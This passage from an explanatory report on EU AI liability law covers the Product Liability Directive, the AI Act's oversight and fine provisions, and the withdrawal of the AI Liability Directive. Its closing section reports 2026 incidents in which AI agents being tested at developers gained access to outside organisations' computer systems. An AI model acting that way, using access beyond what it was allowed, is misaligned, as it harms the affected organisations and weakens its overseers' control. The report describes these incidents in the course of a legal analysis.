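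In the other case, the agent pays a builder's bill of €20,000 into the wrong account, and the bank cannot recover the money. The product, brand and sum are the same, and the error may be just as obvious. But she has suffered no injury, property damage or data corruption. Because her loss is purely financial, the directive gives her no claim, however defective the agent was. She must rely on her contract with the retailer or on national fault-based law.

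If the agent had instead erased her family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them. The two cases differ in the kind of loss, not in how the AI system failed or how autonomous it was. Making the agent an electronic person would not help her, because she already has a defendant but the directive gives her no right to compensation for this kind of loss.

### What the AI Act requires

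The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm rather than to compensate for it. Its main duties fall on providers and deployers. Article 3 defines each as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". Importers, distributors and authorised representatives have duties too.

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which it defines quite differently from Parliament's 2020 draft. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as certain medical devices, or if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control or policing. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even though it is unlikely to injure anyone. If it discriminates, the rejected applicant has no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

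Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum in each case is the lower of the two amounts.

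None of this money goes to the victim. When authorities set a fine, they must consider the damage people suffered and anything the offender did to mitigate it, so a firm may have some reason to pay compensation voluntarily. A victim can complain to the authorities under Article 85, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Article 110 makes collective actions by consumer organisations possible. But the Act contains no general right to damages like the one in the EU's data protection law. Recital 9 leaves existing claims, including those under product liability law, unchanged.

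The two laws do connect at one point. The Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. Recital 46 applies this presumption to products that lack legally required means of recording their operation, and Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs of this kind. A missing log could therefore help the victim prove a defect instead of defeating her claim.

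She will have to wait for that help, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to postpone its high-risk requirements. Work on technical standards and national authorities had been delayed. The requirements for the listed sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. From 9 December 2026 until those dates, victims can invoke other safety legislation, but not the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, still began on 2 August 2026.

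The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one of the ways AI in a product can count as high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so AI that merely assists the user or improves performance is excluded. But the European Parliament and Council also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Someone shown in such an image cannot claim for the invasion of privacy under the Product Liability Directive, but might be able to claim for a diagnosed psychological injury.

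### Legal personality in the two laws

Neither law has a provision on whether an AI system can be a legal person. The AI Act uses the term "legal personality" for notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Its recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people, much as Parliament did in 2020, but this is a statement of purpose, and neither law prohibits legal personhood for AI.

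In principle, a member state could still create electronic persons under its own civil law. Such an entity might even fit the AI Act's definition of a provider or deployer, since both can be legal persons. If it were a high-risk system, it could not oversee itself, because Article 26 of the Act reserves that oversight for humans. Nor could it replace the manufacturer as the defendant in a product liability claim, because Article 15 of the directive prevents national law from excluding the manufacturer's liability to the victim. This answers the critics' fear of an empty shell for injuries and the other damage the directive covers, but not for the customer whose agent lost her €20,000, because the directive does not cover her loss.

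## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the dispute over what is missing

The customer whose AI agent lost her €20,000 and a job applicant rejected by a biased program may both have to prove that somebody was at fault. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive*, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, and members of Parliament still disagree about whether victims need something like it.

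### What the Commission proposed

The proposal kept national fault-based liability. It did not define fault or damage, and it left each country to decide how certain a court must be before accepting a fact. But unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have been open to companies as well as individuals. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes discrimination and invasion of privacy.

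Article 3 would have let someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her ask the provider or deployer for evidence and, if they refused, ask a court to order disclosure before she sued anyone. The conditions and safeguards were much like those for disclosure under the Product Liability Directive. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. "High-risk" meant the same as in the AI Act, so Article 3 would probably not have covered the customer's bill-paying agent.

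Article 4 dealt with causation. A fault-based claim over AI has to connect someone's carelessness to the system's output, and the output to the damage. The connection between carelessness and output is usually the harder one to prove, because it runs through the inside of the system. As EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out, courts would have presumed it under three conditions:

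- The claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage she suffered, or the court presumed this because the defendant withheld evidence.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The claimant proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, caused the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection. For other systems, it applied only if the court considered the connection excessively difficult to prove.

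In 2020 Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of listed systems and a presumption of fault against all other operators. The Commission proposed neither. A cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot would have had to prove that the courier firm was careless before she could rely on Article 4.

The European Commission said that reversing the burden of proof might expose firms to higher liability risks and so hamper innovation. It also argued that the AI products best suited to strict liability were not yet widely available. Its public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission postponed the decision on strict liability. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into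 national law, and the Commission another five to review whether strict liability was needed, so victims could have waited seven years for a proposal.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for one job and lets an AI system reject most of them. The system rejects a well-qualified woman because its provider trained it on the company's past hires, who were nearly all men. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so both articles would have applied.

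She could have asked the provider for evidence about the training data and gone to court if it refused. To succeed against the provider of a high-risk system, she would have had to show a breach of one of the AI Act requirements listed in Article 4, which concern training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action. If she showed that the training data failed the Act's quality criteria, and the judge thought it reasonably likely that the skewed data had influenced her rejection, the judge would have presumed that it did, without requiring her to reconstruct how the system assessed her application.

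But she would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her a loss. If forty candidates were equally strong, she lost a one-in-forty chance of the job. Based on a year's salary of €40,000, that chance is worth €1,000, which may not cover her lawyer's fees. Whether a lost chance counts as damage would have depended on national law.

Under the proposed directive, the applicant could have argued that the employer ignored the provider's instructions or fed the system irrelevant data. But she may not need the directive for that claim, because EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. The directive would have helped her mainly against the provider.

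A small change in the facts could have defeated her claim. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision where the AI system had only provided information or advice. If the system had ranked the applicants and a recruiter had sent the rejections, the provider could have argued that a human made the decision. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That is doubtful if the recruiter follows the ranking every time. The exclusion also fits badly with the AI Act, which requires human oversight of hiring systems and so helps the provider attribute the decision to a human.

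The Commission wrote that the proposal created no new liability claims, so a job applicant harmed by discriminatory recruitment software would have needed an existing right to compensation under national or EU law. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, overstates the proposal by describing it as giving people a right to damages for such software.

### How the proposal ended

Parliament assigned the proposal to Axel Voss, who had drafted the 2020 resolution, but suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's online timeline, *AI liability directive*, the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. In a study that September, Parliament's research service recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and to software generally, and replacing the directive with a regulation. Voss planned to publish a draft report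 in June 2025, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February.

On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to propose something else. Parliament's internal market committee continued preparing its opinion on the proposal. Its draftsman, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, rejected the whole text and welcomed the planned withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. In May the committee published an opinion calling the directive premature and unnecessary.

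Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had been a lead negotiator on the AI Act, tried to save the directive. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that they asked the Commission to include an updated version in its next package of digital simplification measures. The Commission instead published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* notes.

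Some law-firm notes state that Parliament adopted the directive. It never did, and the Commission withdrew the proposal months before the planned vote.

### Deadlock or deregulation?

The Commission blames national governments. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", as Soares reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). He added that Parliament and the Council had not agreed and that nobody expected them to soon.

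The internal market committee's opposition supports this account, but other evidence makes it less convincing. Neither Parliament nor the Council had settled on a position when the Commission gave up on an agreement. The Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing them.

Critics instead blame the withdrawal on deregulation. The Commission presented the same work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had just promised at an AI summit in France to "make it easier" for the AI market to grow. Zenner, who heads Voss's office, recalls that companies complained of "more digital red tape" and calls the withdrawal a mistake.

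The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak suspects American pressure. In the October debate she urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Her political accusation is much weaker evidence than the Commission's own statements about simplification.

Deadlock and deregulation may both have contributed to the directive's withdrawal. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* cites both the lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules. A Commission that wants fewer laws has good reason to start by withdrawing proposals that governments are reluctant to pass.

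### Whether the existing laws are enough

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers the AI Act perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her side relies on the Act's preventive rules, which force companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). For the most advanced models, the Commission says these duties last from the start of the main training run until the provider retires the model. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also had the power to have dangerous models restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

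Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, argues that the EU already has a full rulebook. Parts of it are not yet in force. She warns that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and that Europe cannot shape global rules unless it also leads in developing AI.

Timing strengthens their case, because courts have had no chance to apply the Product Liability Directive's new presumptions and the AI Act's requirements for hiring systems do not apply until December 2027. Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal relied on those requirements, so it would have given the rejected applicant little help against the provider before then. Lawmakers can reasonably wait to see how these two laws work before making firms pay for advice on a third.

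Supporters of the directive reply that prevention does not compensate anyone. Benifei points out that a fine can punish a company but pays the victim nothing, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system has acted autonomously. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back.

Voss argues mainly for harmonisation. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that, while the proposal was still before Parliament, Voss noted that the member states had "27 different liability laws" and denied that a common approach would create an administrative problem for companies. He was also willing to drop the directive if it proved to add no value. The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable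 risks*, likewise argues that withdrawal means more fragmentation, not simplification.

This side can also claim to be helping business. Zenner argues that clear liability rules would turn uncertain exposures into risks that firms can price, and that developers are usually best placed to manage them. The Commission made a similar argument in 2022. It cited a survey of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, in which 43% named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most common answer. It estimated that its preferred approach, including the later review of strict liability, would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market. These are the Commission's forecasts for its own proposal, but they make it harder for the Commission to present the withdrawal as an obvious gain for business.

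The critics are right that there is a gap, but the 2022 text would have filled less of it than they suggest. Victims would still have had to prove fault in most cases. The 27 national regimes would also have remained, since the proposal left fault and damage to national law and let states keep rules more favourable to claimants. The customer who lost €20,000, for example, would still have had a better chance of compensation under French law than under German law, which rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness outside a contract.

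Bertolini's July 2025 study for the legal affairs committee supports the critics' diagnosis but not simply reviving the withdrawn proposal. He found that neither the proposal nor the Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. He called for a separate strict liability regime for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them.

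Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, and a common regime would reduce the differences between countries. But strict liability suits accidents much better than hiring. A robot that breaks a cyclist's leg has clearly caused damage. A hiring program may reject 1,999 of 2,000 applicants, and the law cannot sensibly compensate them all. The law would still need a rule about which rejections are wrongful, and a rejected applicant would still have to show that hers was one of them.

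### The agent incidents and the renewed dispute

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several leading developers gained access to outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents renewed calls for liability rules, because existing laws may not cover a model still in testing. The AI Act focuses on products placed on the market or put into service, and experts disagree about how far the AI Office can act before that stage, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

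Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that AI liability had been neglected since the start of the Commission's term. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

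If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company must rely mainly on national fault-based law, because companies cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. Even an individual's claim under the directive might fail, because the developer could argue that it never put the model on the market.

The withdrawn proposal would have let companies bring claims, but it probably would not have helped them much here. A general-purpose model under test is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. It is also not hard to prove what the agent did if the developer has reported the incident. The main dispute would be whether the developer took enough care to contain the test, and the proposal still required the claimant to prove a lack of care under existing law.

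Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. She compares AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. The Product Liability Directive already makes the developer of defective commercial software liable in much the same way if the software injures someone after release. Her comparison works better as an argument for covering tests, because the directive may not compensate people injured during them.

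The debate of 22 October divided the parties that support von der Leyen. Socialists wanted the directive back, while Kokalari accused them and the Greens of living on a "different planet". Síkela defended the withdrawal in the plenary, saying that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Members had also called for the directive's revival in a written question, E-10-2026-003743, but the Commission did not appear to have published an answer by early December.

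Voss belongs to the same political family as Kokalari but proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market, notification of incidents, and liability requirements. In November, the liberal group in Parliament held a seminar on another part of the problem, who is responsible when AI chatbots harm children (Renew Europe, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?*, 2026).

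None of these politicians has proposed legal personality for AI in this dispute, and neither has Bertolini in his 2025 recommendations. Those who want new rules want companies to pay. Stanciuc reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
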